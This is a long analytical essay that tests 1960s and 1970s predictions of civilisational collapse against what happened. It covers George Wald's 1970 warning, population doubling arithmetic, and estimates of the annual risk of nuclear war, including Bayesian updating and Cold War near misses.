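# Predictions of civilisational collapse from the 1960s and 1970s and what happened afterwards

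## The warnings of the 1960s and 1970s and how a forecast is judged

Between about 1960 and 1980, prominent scientists and institutions warned that famine, overpopulation, resource exhaustion, pollution or nuclear war could end or cripple civilisation within decades. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in *The Population Bomb* (1968). In 1970 George Wald, a Harvard biologist and Nobel laureate, said civilisation would end within fifteen or thirty years unless people acted at once. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study for an international discussion group called the Club of Rome, used a computer model to simulate how economic growth might lead to collapse. Most of the dates in these warnings have now passed, so the forecasts can be compared with what happened.

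### The world of the late 1960s

About 3.5 billion people were alive in the late 1960s, and their number was growing by about 2 per cent a year, faster than ever before. The US National Academies' *World Population Problems* (1963) showed the acceleration in the time the population took to double. The first doubling after the time of Christ took about 1,700 years, the next about 200, and the one after that less than 100. The next would take 35 years at the rate of the early 1960s. The population was growing so fast because antibiotics, safe water and cheap insecticides against malaria had cut death rates in poor countries, while birth rates there had hardly changed. Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, halved its death rate in less than ten years.

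Food supplies in Asia looked unlikely to keep pace with demand. Drought cut India's grain harvest from a record 88 million tons to 72 million in the crop year 1965–66, and a second bad harvest followed. In his *Special Message to the Congress on Food for India*, President Lyndon Johnson (1967) reported that India had got through the first year by importing almost 11 million tons of grain and drawing on its emergency reserves. He added that half the world's people faced the same problem.

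The United States and the Soviet Union were meanwhile building nuclear weapons by the thousand. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). Kristensen and Norris (2013) estimate in *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* that the world total kept rising until 1986, when it stood at over 70,000.

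Pollution was visible in large cities. Smog hung over Los Angeles and New York, and American law did little about it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says in its own history that before 1970 a factory could legally pour black smoke into the air or tip toxic waste into a stream. Twenty million Americans demonstrated on the first Earth Day in April 1970. In October 1973, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States and some of its allies. The price of crude oil roughly quadrupled within months, and drivers who had never known a fuel shortage queued for petrol.

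Two pieces of journalism suggest how familiar predictions of an early end had become. In *All About the End of the World*, published in the Harvard student newspaper in October 1969, John G. Short announced that the world would be over in twenty or thirty years. Anyone who argued that it would survive to 2000, he wrote, would be "laughed off the podium". The article is at least half satire, but the joke would only work on readers who had heard the serious version many times. *The 10 Most Likely Real-Life Catastrophes*, published in the New York weekly The Village Voice in 1975, is much more serious, and grades each disaster by probability, size and timetable. It rated massive famine "almost a certainty", with 50 million deaths a year, perhaps starting in 1975. It also rated the chance of a deadly cooling of the climate "good" and of a deadly warming "fair to good", though on a longer timetable.

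Such articles are evidence of what editors and students found believable, but not of how many other people agreed. President Richard Nixon used similar language in a foreign policy report, reproduced on the University of Groningen's *Population Control* page. He wrote of "a rush toward a Malthusian nightmare", but immediately added that this was surely not the world's destiny. The phrase refers to Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued around 1800 that population tends to outgrow its food supply. Parents seem to have worried less. In late 1969, American Heritage's *Catastrophe By The Numbers*, itself an alarmed article, complained that 41 per cent of Americans in a recent Gallup poll still considered four or more children ideal.

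### Forecasts, scenarios and conditions

A forecast is a statement that something will happen by some date, or has a stated probability of happening by then. The economist Robert Heilbroner made a clear one in The New York Review of Books in April 1970. In a review of a book by Paul and Anne Ehrlich, he wrote that the carbon dioxide content of the air would double by 2000.

A scenario describes what would follow if certain assumptions held, with no claim that they will. In the University of Michigan's student newspaper, Howard Kohn and David Weir (1969) printed a decade-by-decade timetable of disaster up to 2000. In it, smog kills 90,000 people in Los Angeles in a single week of the 1970s, and by the end the survivors huddle at the South Pole. If the timetable is read as a story about what might happen, it is a scenario, and the fact that those deaths never occurred does not make it wrong.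 But Kohn and Weir also wrote that if people came to accept mass death as a cure for overpopulation, the timetable would become "not only possible but probable". That is a claim about the world, and readers can judge whether it was right. Many texts of the period shift between scenario and forecast in this way, sometimes within a paragraph.

Kohn and Weir arrived at a conditional forecast, which applies only if a stated condition is met. The condition often begins with "unless". Johnson, for example, told Congress that more than 70 million Indians would experience near famine in 1967 unless substantial imports, perhaps 10 million tons, made up for the poor harvest.

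A self-defeating forecast is a warning that does not come true because people acted on it. India's first drought year is an example if Johnson's account is right. According to that account, drought threatened millions with starvation, 42 other countries joined the United States in sending help, and India had no famine.

People whose predictions have failed are often drawn to this last category, but it needs more proof than it usually gets. Somebody must have acted because of the warning, and that action must have prevented the disaster. President John F. Kennedy predicted that perhaps 25 states would have nuclear weapons by the end of the 1970s. Only ten have ever built them, though by some estimates as many as 56 have at some time been able to start a programme. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) counts this among the successes of policy, and the Non-Proliferation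 Treaty of 1968 is a good reason to think this is partly right. But a government can also give up the bomb because of its cost or because an ally offers protection, so it is hard to say how much of the gap between 25 and ten is due to the warning.

### Exponential growth and doubling time

Many of the warnings rest on the arithmetic of exponential growth, which is growth by a constant percentage a year. The doubling time stays the same however large the quantity becomes, and in years it is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. A quantity growing at p per cent a year doubles in T years when (1 + p/100)^T = 2, which gives T = ln 2 / ln(1 + p/100), where ln is the natural logarithm. For small rates this is close to 69.3/p, and 70 is easier to divide. A population growing at 1 per cent a year doubles in about 70 years, at 2 per cent in 35, and at 3.5 per cent, which Mexico had reached in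 the early 1960s, in 20.

Several of the period's most startling population figures rest on little more than an assumption of steady 2 per cent annual growth, which doubles a population about every 35 years. At that rate, the 3.5 billion people alive in 1968 would become 7 billion in 2003 and 14 billion in 2038. Heilbroner, in The New York Review of Books, gave 4 billion for 1975 and 8 billion for 2010, one doubling in 35 years. American Heritage predicted 15 billion by the time a child born in 1969 turned seventy, about two doublings.

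The National Academies extended the calculation much further. At 2 per cent a year, the three billion people of the early 1960s would become more than 150 billion in two centuries. Had the same rate held since the time of Christ, there would already have been 100 people on every square foot of land. In the terms above this is a scenario, built on a constant growth rate that the scientists chose because it could not hold. It shows that the growth rate had to fall, through fewer births or more deaths, but not which of the two it would be, or when. To predict that, a forecaster needs evidence about farming, medicine and family size, and the forecasters of the time disagreed about these matters.

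The rate did fall, from about 2 per cent a year until 1973 to 1.4 per cent in 2000 and just under 1 per cent in 2024, according to the World Bank series in *Population Growth for World*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in its FRED database. Our World in Data's *Two centuries of rapid global population growth will come to an end* (2023) attributes the slowdown to a halving of the world's fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have at current birth rates. Had growth stayed at 2 per cent, the population would have risen from 3.5 billion in 1968 to about 11 billion by 2026. The United Nations projection for July 2026, reproduced in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), was 8.3 billion. World population is still growing, but no longer exponentially, as Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* points out.

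American Heritage warned that even if the percentage growth rate slipped somewhat, the world would add more people each year than the year before. This was broadly right for about two decades. In 1969 the article put the increase at 190,000 a day, or about 69 million a year; in 1987, with five billion people and growth of 1.8 per cent, it was about 90 million. By 2025 it had fallen back to 69 million, according to Our World in Data, although the population was more than twice as large as in 1969. A judgement of the warning therefore depends on the year in which it is checked.

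### Six verdicts

Sorting predictions into right and wrong loses too much. The table sets out six verdicts, each with a small example from the texts above.

| Verdict | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Came true | The event happened by the stated date | Four billion people by 1975 |
| Came true late or in part | The event happened after the date, or on a smaller scale | Eight billion people by 2010; the world reached that number in 2022 |
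| Did not come true | The date passed without the event | A doubling of carbon dioxide in the air by 2000; the rise from 1970 was about 14 per cent |
| Condition met, so not tested | The forecaster named a way out, and people took it | Famine in India in 1966 unless other countries sent grain; they did |
| Not yet due | The date lies in the future | Fifteen billion people by about 2039 |
| Too vague to judge | No observation would settle the matter | The planet "starts to become uninhabitable" in about twenty years |

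No fixed number of years separates a late success from a failure. The world's population reached eight billion twelve years after the date given in a forty-year forecast. That forecast can fairly be called late, because the population was still growing towards eight billion when the date passed. A forecast of worldwide famine is better described as a failure if the famine has not begun half a century after its predicted date.

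The verdict "condition met, so not tested" is the easiest to abuse. It applies only where people did roughly what the forecaster said they must, on roughly the scale the forecaster asked for. If they did not, and the disaster still didn't happen, the forecast did not come true, even if people did good work elsewhere. The verdict also doesn't count in the forecaster's favour. Famine would probably have struck India in 1966 without the imported grain, but the evidence for that has to come from the size of the harvest, because the forecast was never tested.

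A forecast can look wrong before it is due. United Nations demographers expect about nine billion people in 2037, so the forecast of fifteen billion in 2039 is very unlikely to come true.

### Why the exact words matter

Lists of failed doomsday predictions are popular, and their compilers often copy from one another. A quotation that is copied repeatedly tends to lose its date, an "unless" clause, or a following sentence that partly retracted it. The date is essential because readers can't check a prediction that something will happen "within twenty years" without knowing when the twenty years began.

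Forecasts in Heilbroner's review are easy to misattribute. He told his readers that he would paraphrase the Ehrlichs' case freely, as if it were his own, so a sentence in the review may reflect their view, his view or a blend of both. For example, he reported that a 1968 UNESCO conference had concluded that air pollution alone would start to make the planet uninhabitable in about twenty years. Anyone who quotes this from The New York Review of Books is quoting a summary that is second-hand at best, and Heilbroner himself remarked that "starts to" was imprecise.

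The table treats his figure of eight billion people as a plain forecast, as a list of predictions would. He wrote that growth "threatens" to produce eight billion by 2010, but that the true number would probably be somewhat smaller because the earth could not carry so many. The population in 2010 was about seven billion. He was right that it would be smaller but wrong about the reason, which was that people had smaller families. Short's opening sentence would also look like a failed prophecy to a reader who had not seen the jokes that follow it.

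Before judging a forecast, therefore, a reader has to find the original text, or the nearest surviving record of it, and establish who made the forecast, when, and what conditions they attached.

### The choice of cases

The warnings examined below were prominent in their day, survive in a traceable text, and contain at least one claim that can be checked against later data. These criteria suit a close study, but we can't use the selected warnings to calculate what share of all the period's forecasts came true, because nobody has a complete list of those forecasts and the famous ones are an unusual sample.

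The nearest thing to a count is *Apocalypse now* (Rode and Fischbeck, 2021), a study of predictions of climate catastrophe. Their university's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), reports 79 such predictions since 1970, of which 48 had expired by the end of 2020, all of them wrong. Only 11 of the 79 date from before 2000, and some come from the same few people repeating themselves, so the result doesn't show that warnings in general have a success rate of zero. Prince Charles, one of those people, warned of collapse "if actions were not taken", so his forecast can't be judged wrong without checking whether they were. Rode and Fischbeck also stress that people can observe a forecast of the apocalypse only when it fails, since a correct one would leave nobody to record the result. This is strictly true only of forecasts that everyone will die, because a famine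 that killed a tenth of humanity would leave many witnesses.

Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty turned up less often in web searches than forecasts that did not. If the press of 1970 also gave such forecasts less coverage, and there is little reason to think it didn't, then the best-remembered warnings are likely to be more confident than typical expert opinion at the time. People also forget cautious forecasts that turn out to be right. Demographers predicted the slowdown in population growth, as Our World in Data points out, but hardly anyone quotes them for it.

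## George Wald's warning of 1970

George Wald joined Harvard in 1934 and shared the 1967 Nobel prize in physiology or medicine for research on how the eye detects light. He became famous outside biology after giving a speech against the Vietnam War and nuclear weapons, *A Generation in Search of a Future*, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March 1969. Stations in several cities broadcast it, and The New Yorker, The Progressive and the New York Post reprinted it. In The Harvard Crimson's *For Wald Science Sets the Stage* (1977), he said the speech had changed his life "more than the Nobel prize", because activists who wanted publicity now came to him. He received many invitations to speak, and in 1970 he gave his best-known warning more than once.

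### The sentence and the speech

Popular lists of failed predictions attribute to Wald a one-sentence warning that civilisation "will end within 15 or 30 years" unless people take "immediate action" against the "problems facing mankind". A blog post called *1970 earth day predictions* (2011) prints the sentence in quotation marks above his name. *Here's How Wrong Past Environmental Predictions Have Been*, a column reposted on the sermon website SermonAudio, dates it to the year "when Earth Day was conceived". Neither gives a place or a day, so a reader will naturally assume that Wald said it on Earth Day itself, 22 April.

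The New York Times reported the warning on 19 November 1970, almost seven months later. The famous sentence is probably a reporter's summary, not Wald's wording. "Problems facing mankind" is a phrase a journalist might use to shorten a list, and "15 or 30 years" is an odd way to give a range. Wald put both points differently in the fullest surviving text of the warning.

George Wald gave his warning in a speech on 31 January 1970, nearly three months before the first Earth Day, at a conference on theology and ecology at Saint Xavier College in Chicago. The journal Zygon printed an edited transcript as *Decision and Destiny* (1970). Much of the speech is about stars, the origin of life and natural selection. Halfway through, Wald turns to pollution and urges his audience not to treat it in isolation. He describes a "whole galaxy of absolutely shattering problems", all reaching a crisis together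 and "threatening the whole human enterprise within the next fifteen to at most thirty years".

This claim is weaker than the one in the lists. In Chicago Wald said that problems would threaten humanity by some time between 1985 and 2000, whereas in the newspaper sentence civilisation ends by then. The Chicago passage also has no "unless", though he implied one by adding that people would have to deal with the problems as a package. He may well have spoken more strongly in November.

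Even the transcript contains a mistake. In it, Wald gives the American share of the world's population as one-sixth, when it was about one-eighteenth. He or the transcriber probably garbled "6 per cent".

### Platt's "crisis of crises"

Wald credited the phrase "crisis of crises" to John Platt, a biophysicist at the University of Michigan. Platt had been writing about the speed of change for years, and in *The Step to Man* (1965) he suggested that it might be converging on a unique transformation of human life. By the time Science published his article *What We Must Do* in November 1969, he was much less sure that people would live to see that transformation. The theologian Kenneth Cauthen reprinted the article's gloomiest passages in *Christian Biopolitics*. There Platt compares humanity to a rocket on its launching pad, which may blow up before anyone can steer it, and warns that the crises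 of the next decade "may kill us all". He still called himself an optimist, because he thought that people who got through the decade would enter a far better world.

In October 1969, before Platt's argument appeared in Science, President Nixon's adviser on urban affairs, Daniel Moynihan, referred to it at a meeting of NATO countries in Brussels. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Mankind's Survival Prospects*, Moynihan recalled that the physicist Leo Szilard had once put the "half-life" of mankind at between 10 and 20 years, and said Platt would argue that things were now worse. Moynihan's own figure was five to ten years or less, which gave people "even less than a 50-50 chance of living until 1980".

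A half-life is the time over which the chance of survival falls to one half. With a constant half-life of H years, the chance of surviving t years is (1/2)^(t/H). Wald gave no odds in Chicago, but over the thirty years he allowed, a half-life of ten years gives one chance in eight of survival, and a half-life of five years gives one in 64. Survival to 2000 therefore counts heavily against Moynihan's figures but does not refute them.

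Platt mainly proposed a research programme. He wanted scientists to mobilise as they had in the Second World War, with new centres on the scale of Los Alamos, where the atomic bomb was built. Teams at these centres would work on ways of keeping the peace, on food and contraception, and on the theory of conflicts in which both sides can win or both can lose.

Such a programme would be pointless with a ten-year deadline if societies needed thirty years to change, so Platt tried to show that they could change faster. He and Karl Deutsch, a political scientist, had studied some 40 major achievements in social science, from opinion polls to game theory. He also pointed out that governments had put the Test-Ban Treaty and the Moscow–Washington "hot line" into effect within two to ten years of the first proposal. He wrote that more than half of the major social innovations since 1940 had been adopted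 or had widespread effects in less than 12 years. The evidence is weaker than it looks because he was counting successes, which indicate how fast an invention spreads once people want it but not how often somebody finds one that works.

### The parts of the warning

In his Chicago speech, Wald put the world's population at about 3.5 billion, which he thought was already too many, and said that "by all present indications" it would double by the end of the century. The population in 2000 was about 6.1 billion. It reached seven billion, double Wald's figure, around 2011, about eleven years late.

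Other scientists used similar numbers. According to Time, the biologist Barry Commoner told a scientific meeting in Boston that projections of six to eight billion people pointed to a global catastrophe, "probably within the next generation". The world passed six billion in 1999 and eight billion in 2022. Commoner and Wald were roughly right about the size of the population but much less accurate about the consequences.

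Wald said that famine "on an unprecedented scale" would strike many parts of the world, probably long before 2000. This did not come true. There were terrible famines in the following decades, but none killed as many people as China's famine of 1959 to 1961.

Immediately afterwards, however, he told his audience that "famine is not the heart of the problem". Food supplies, he said, had grown slightly faster than population over the previous ten years. A famous demographer, he added, believed that the earth could support 40 billion people if they gave up meat. Wald did not dispute the arithmetic, but he objected to treating human life as an exercise in keeping as many people alive as possible, and said that the essential problem was its "quality and meaning". By that standard the world was "almost surely already overpopulated". He made the same point to students at another lecture, which the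 student journalist John Crea reported in *Nuclear war, population threaten man's existence*.

Wald did predict famine, and a fair account of his warning can't leave that out, but most of his case was about other things. His deeper claim is a judgement about what makes life worth living, which can't be disproved with harvest figures.

Wald also rejected the idea that the poor were to blame, a point that lists of failed predictions about overpopulation rarely mention. He said an American child used fifty times as much of the world's resources as an Indian child, so the main problem was "controlling the affluent".

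Wald also warned that if people polluted the oceans enough, they would have to do without "something more than fish on Friday". He said that algae near the surface of the sea carried out close to 90 per cent of the world's photosynthesis, the process that puts oxygen into the air. Later estimates put the ocean's share nearer to half. He also said that living things renew all the oxygen in the atmosphere every two thousand years. At that rate, if photosynthesis stopped everywhere and every creature somehow kept breathing as before, thirty years would use up only about 1.5 per cent of the oxygen, and people would starve long before they suffocated. Wald's warning about the oceans is too vague to judge, because he never said how much pollution was enough or when the seas would reach that point.

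Wald said less about war in the speech than his reputation would suggest. He wanted the Vietnam War stopped, and said that humanity could now wipe out itself and the rest of life. He gave no date or probability for nuclear war in the Chicago speech, although in his 1969 speech he had cited an estimate of 2 per cent a year.

### Testing the "unless"

A forecast with the form "unless people do this, civilisation will end by that date" has four possible outcomes.

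| | People took the action | People did not take the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilisation survived** | Condition met, so not tested | Did not come true |
| **Civilisation ended** | Not tested; the forecaster never promised that the action would be enough | Came true |

Only one of the four cases refutes the forecast, and nobody can recognise it without knowing what would have counted as taking the action, which the newspaper sentence does not define. Somebody is always taking "immediate action" against some of the "problems facing mankind", and most of the problems always remain. A defender of the forecast can therefore say that the world acted, and a critic can say that it did not. From that sentence alone, the forecast is too vague to judge.

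In Chicago, Wald was more specific. He asked for safe, convenient and preferably free birth control all over the world, and legal abortion on the same terms, so that no woman would have an unwanted child. "Will that be enough?" he asked. "Let us get there and see." On pollution, he warned against letting industry carry on polluting while a second industry, perhaps another division of the same company, cleaned up after it. He wanted factories and carmakers to stop the pollution at its source.

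| What Wald asked for | By 1985 | By 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| An end to the Vietnam War | American troops left in 1973 and the war ended in 1975 | Done |
| Birth control for everyone | Use had risen quickly in much of Asia and Latin America | More than 100 million women who wanted to avoid pregnancy still used no method |
| Legal and safe abortion everywhere | Legal in the United States, France and India, among others | Still banned or tightly restricted in most of Latin America and Africa |
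| Pollution stopped at its source | Rich countries had strict new laws, which carmakers met largely by adding catalytic converters | The United States had taken lead out of petrol for cars, but industrial pollution was growing fast in Asia |
| All the problems treated as a package | Governments handled them separately | No change |

Only the first of these was done in full. Wald had told his audience in Chicago that Uruguay had three abortions, mostly secret and dangerous, for every live birth. Uruguay did not legalise abortion until 2012. People did much of what he wanted, but not immediately or on the scale he asked for. If the forecast is read as saying that civilisation would end by 2000 unless everything on this list was done, it did not come true.

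Contraception helped people to have smaller families, which slowed population growth. A defender of Wald could argue that such partial action was enough to save civilisation, but if so, Wald was wrong to say that it needed the full programme. The defender could still argue that partial action prevented some lesser disaster, though that would be a new claim needing its own evidence.

This verdict does not apply to the weaker Chicago wording, but only because that wording predicts so little. If Wald meant merely that grave problems would threaten humanity before 2000, it is hard to think of anything that could have proved him wrong, since the existence of nuclear weapons was enough to make the claim true.

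Wald later changed his mind about the remedy. Free contraception had been one of his main demands in Chicago, but in February 1979 he told an audience at North Carolina State University in Raleigh that distributing more contraceptives would not solve the population problem. He said there was "only one way" to solve it, which was to assure parents that their children would survive. Poor couples, he explained, had many children so that one or two would be left to look after their parents.

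### Why the year 2000

Wald did not explain in the Chicago speech where the figures of fifteen and thirty years came from, and they aren't Platt's. Platt had a single decade in mind in 1969. When the Dutch journalist Willem Oltmans interviewed him in December 1972 for *On Growth* (1974), Platt said people must begin to solve the problems within "five or ten years", which moved his latest date from 1979 to 1982.

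Wald came closest to giving a reason in Raleigh. He said the industrial revolution had put population, pollution, fuel use, armaments and much else on exponential curves, all "reaching for the moon at just about the same time", the year 2000. But an exponential curve has a constant doubling time, so the point where it seems to shoot upwards depends on the scale of the chart. To get a date from such a curve, a forecaster has to know the limit it will reach, such as the amount of oil in the ground or the largest harvest that farmers can grow, and Wald gave no such limits.

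In the same speech, Wald said that population was "coming under control better than anyone had imagined a few years ago". He now hoped that it might level off at about 11 billion by 2100, which he called the best possible outcome. In their 2024 projections, United Nations demographers expected the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

He was gloomier about food. He said the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yielding crops grown with fertiliser and irrigation, was "already bankrupt" because it depended on fossil fuels, which had been expensive since 1973. He estimated that farmers were growing enough grain for 15 billion people, but said many were starving because traders sent food where it was profitable and so much grain went to feed cattle. His estimate was much too high. The world's annual grain harvest was then roughly 1.5 billion tonnes, which would have given 15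 billion people 100 kilograms each, or less than 1,000 kilocalories a day. It would have been ample for the roughly four billion people then alive.

In Chicago, Wald had tied population growth to every other problem, and by his own account it was easing. Yet he told the audience in Raleigh that he found it hard to imagine humanity lasting long after 2000. *Great Issue*, in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine, reports that he gave a similar warning at Dartmouth College that year, but there he made it conditional on people failing to master technology soon. He said in Raleigh that the immediate threat was now nuclear weapons, which might be used at any moment. That is no reason to fear 2000 more than any other year.

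## Estimates of the chance of nuclear war

Because a nuclear war could begin on any day, a yearly probability describes the danger better than a predicted date. A Harvard colleague of Wald's put the chance of full-scale nuclear war at 2 per cent a year. Two other well-known estimates from the 1960s, by the novelist C. P. Snow and the physicist Leo Szilard, were much higher. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is strong evidence against Snow's estimate, fairly strong evidence against Szilard's and only weak evidence against the 2 per cent figure.

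### Snow, Szilard and the Harvard professor

In a speech to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in New York in December 1960, Snow called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. He had trained as a scientist and recruited scientists for the British government during the Second World War. His book *The Physicists* (1980) reprints the speech as "The moral un-neutrality of science". The political scientist John Mueller quotes the word "certainty" in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (Cato Institute, 2018), alongside other confident predictions of the period.

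Mueller leaves out a condition reported in *Taking Stock of 1960*, a New Year's Day sermon that Daniel Jeremy Silver (1961) gave a few days after Snow's speech. In Silver's version, Snow said the bomb would fall through "malice or madness or folly or mistake" unless there were "definite arrangements for peace and disarmament". Silver added that civilisation would fall with it, which may be his own conclusion and not Snow's.

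Governments did sign the Test-Ban Treaty in 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, but neither treaty removed any American or Soviet warheads, and the world had far more warheads in 1970 than in 1960. Snow's forecast did not come true, because governments had not disarmed and no nuclear weapon exploded in the 1960s except in tests.

Szilard's estimate is harder to establish because it survives only second-hand. Moynihan quoted the "half-life" of 10 to 20 years in October 1969, five years after Szilard died. Szilard (1962) was vaguer and more pessimistic in *Are We on the Road to War?*, writing that "our chances of getting through the next ten years without war are slim". If "slim" means one chance in five, the implied half-life was little more than four years.

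Szilard argued that the great powers had followed the line of least resistance since 1945 and that this led to an unlimited arms race. He thought war was inevitable unless America and Russia changed their behaviour. His article was the text of a speech he had given at nine colleges and universities to recruit members for a political movement, who would give 2 per cent of their income to election campaigns. That purpose gave him a reason to stress the danger, though he seems to have believed what he said.

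The third estimate has the least support. In his speech of 4 March 1969, Wald said he had recently asked "a distinguished professor of government at Harvard" for the odds of full-scale nuclear war. The professor put the probability at 2 per cent a year, "provided that the situation remains about as it is now". Wald did not name the professor or say how he had reached the number. Public estimates from within the American government in the 1960s and 1970s ranged from 0.5 to 2 per cent a year, so the professor's figure was not unusual.

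The three men were talking about different events. Snow meant the explosion of a few bombs, the professor meant an all-out war, and Moynihan applied Szilard's phrase to the survival of the species. Other scientists distinguished these events more carefully. Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and nine others warned in a 1955 manifesto, reprinted in *Has Man a Future?* (Russell, 1961), that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. They added that no expert would call the worst results certain, and they gave no odds that such a war would happen. The calculations below treat Szilard's half-life as a chance of all-out war, the danger he wrote about in 1962.

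### The arithmetic of annual hazard

An annual hazard is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If the hazard is h every year, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through t years is (1 − h)^t. The chance that the event happens within t years is therefore 1 − (1 − h)^t.

At 2 per cent a year, the chance of war between 1969 and 1990 was 1 − 0.98^21, or about 35 per cent, and by 2000 it was 1 − 0.98^31, or about 47 per cent. Wald told his audience "about one in three" and "about fifty-fifty", so his arithmetic was correct. Adding up 31 years at 2 per cent would give 62 per cent, which is too high because each year's 2 per cent applies only if war has not already broken out.

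A half-life of H years corresponds to an annual risk of 1 − (1/2)^(1/H). This is about 6.7 per cent for a half-life of ten years and about 3.4 per cent for twenty.

| Estimate | Annual hazard | No war by 1990 | No war by 2000 | No war by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard, half-life of 10 years | 6.7% | 23% | 12% | 2% |
| Szilard, half-life of 20 years | 3.4% | 48% | 34% | 14% |
| Harvard professor | 2% | 65% | 53% | 32% |

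All three rows start in 1969, which favours Szilard's estimate. He made it no later than 1964, and counting from that year lowers the chances it implies of no war by 2026 to about 1 and 12 per cent.

Snow's forecast fits the table badly because certainty that a bomb would go off within ten years leaves no chance of avoiding it. Even 99 per cent confidence would imply an annual chance of about 37 per cent.

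### What the absence of war shows

Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, one estimate gains credibility over another if it made what actually happened more probable. Suppose that in 1969 somebody thought 6.7 and 2 per cent equally likely to be the correct annual chance of nuclear war. The chance of going 57 years without one was about 2 per cent under the higher figure and 32 per cent under the lower. After those 57 years without nuclear war, the odds are about 16 to 1 in favour of the lower figure.

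The next table adds a more optimistic estimate of 0.5 per cent a year, the bottom of the American government's range, and gives all four estimates equal starting weight. The last column shows each starting weight multiplied by the chance of peace under that estimate, then scaled so that the column adds up to 100 per cent.

| Annual hazard | Weight in 1969 | Chance of no war, 1969–2026 | Weight in 2026 |
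|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 25% | 2% | 2% |
| 3.4% | 25% | 14% | 11% |
| 2% | 25% | 32% | 26% |
| 0.5% | 25% | 75% | 61% |

Szilard's shorter half-life has lost almost all its weight and his longer one more than half, but the weight of the professor's 2 per cent a year has barely changed. Its odds against the optimist's estimate have fallen by a factor of only 2.4, so anybody who had a good independent reason to believe it in 1969 could still believe it. At 2 per cent a year, the chance of peace lasting would not fall to one in twenty until about 2117. Snow's certainty, taken literally, was proved wrong when the ten years ended without an explosion. If his confidence is read as 99 per cent, that outcome was 50 times more likely under a forecast of even odds of an explosion by the end of 1970.

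The weights depend on which hazards are in the table, so adding a hazard of 0.01 per cent would lower the weight of every other one. The method also assumes that a nuclear war would leave survivors to observe it.

Another difficulty is that the professor's figure applied to the situation in early 1969, which did not last. When the risk changes from year to year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war over the whole period is the product of the chances of avoiding it in each year. The 57 years without nuclear war are therefore evidence about the whole period rather than about the conditions he had in mind. The yearly risk could have been 2 per cent in 1969 and 0.2 per cent in 1995.

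Mueller draws a stronger conclusion from the long peace, arguing in his Cato Institute article that either people have been extraordinarily lucky or the risks were overstated. This is a fair objection to Snow's estimate but not to the 2 per cent estimate, under which peace had a chance of nearly one in three of lasting this long. His better argument draws on archival work by the historian Vojtech Mastny, who found that Warsaw Pact war plans all assumed an attack by NATO, and concluded that Soviet leaders did not want a major war in the first place. This is a good reason to put the chance of a deliberate Soviet attack low, but it does much less to rule out a war that began by mistake.

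### The near misses

Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, compares each year of nuclear deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means war. By 2011 the coin had landed tails 66 times in a row, which made the chance of heads hard to estimate. He argues that the record contains more information than the results alone, because war came close in some years, as if the coin had teetered before landing tails.

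The world was on the brink of nuclear war for longest in October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba and blockaded the island. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between 33 and 50 per cent, according to HuffPost's *The Top 10 Reasons to Reduce the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*. If he was right, the two-week crisis carried the same risk as 20 to 34 years at the professor's estimate of 2 per cent a year.

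Kennedy did not know about one of the worst moments, when American destroyer crews dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Beard and Bronson, the captain wanted to fire it but another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, overruled him, and hardly anyone knew of this until 2002. The account is based largely on the memory of one man aboard, and other Soviet submariners have doubted that the captain seriously meant to fire.

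On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked directly with radar and satellite stations, which had detected no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes. By then, fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had left without him.

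On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, reported the warning as a false alarm, later explaining that a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as rocket exhaust. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors would probably have waited for ground radar to confirm an attack, though he has since become known as the man who saved the world.

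Historians also disagree about Able Archer, a NATO exercise of November 1983 that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *99.9% Safe Maneuvers* lists it with the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973 among the less well-known near misses. An American intelligence review concluded in 1990 that Soviet leaders may have feared an attack under cover of the exercise. The historian Simon Miles, who worked from Warsaw Pact archives, found little sign that they did.

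Lesser alarms were routine. Vice reports an analysis by the risk researcher Seth Baum that used a figure of 43 to 255 false alarms a year between 1977 and 1983. They gave the system hundreds of chances to fail, but people recognised the mistake every time. If each alarm had a one in a thousand chance of leading to war, the annual chance of war from these alarms was between 4 and 23 per cent. They added almost nothing to the risk if the chance was one in a million. Seven years without a war rule out the highest probabilities but cannot distinguish one in ten thousand from one in a million, and nobody has a better way of measuring the chance that a false alarm leads to war.

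Snow was wrong about the 1960s, but he came much closer to being right than his critics usually mention. His word "mistake" also covers accidents with the weapons themselves. Four weeks after his speech, an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. An engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the safety of American warheads, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

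### Treaties, hotlines and safer weapons

In 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The following June, their governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link, which leaders used during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. In 1971 the two governments promised to tell each other at once about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Sandia's engineers spent much of the 1970s redesigning American warheads so that fires and plane crashes could not detonate them.

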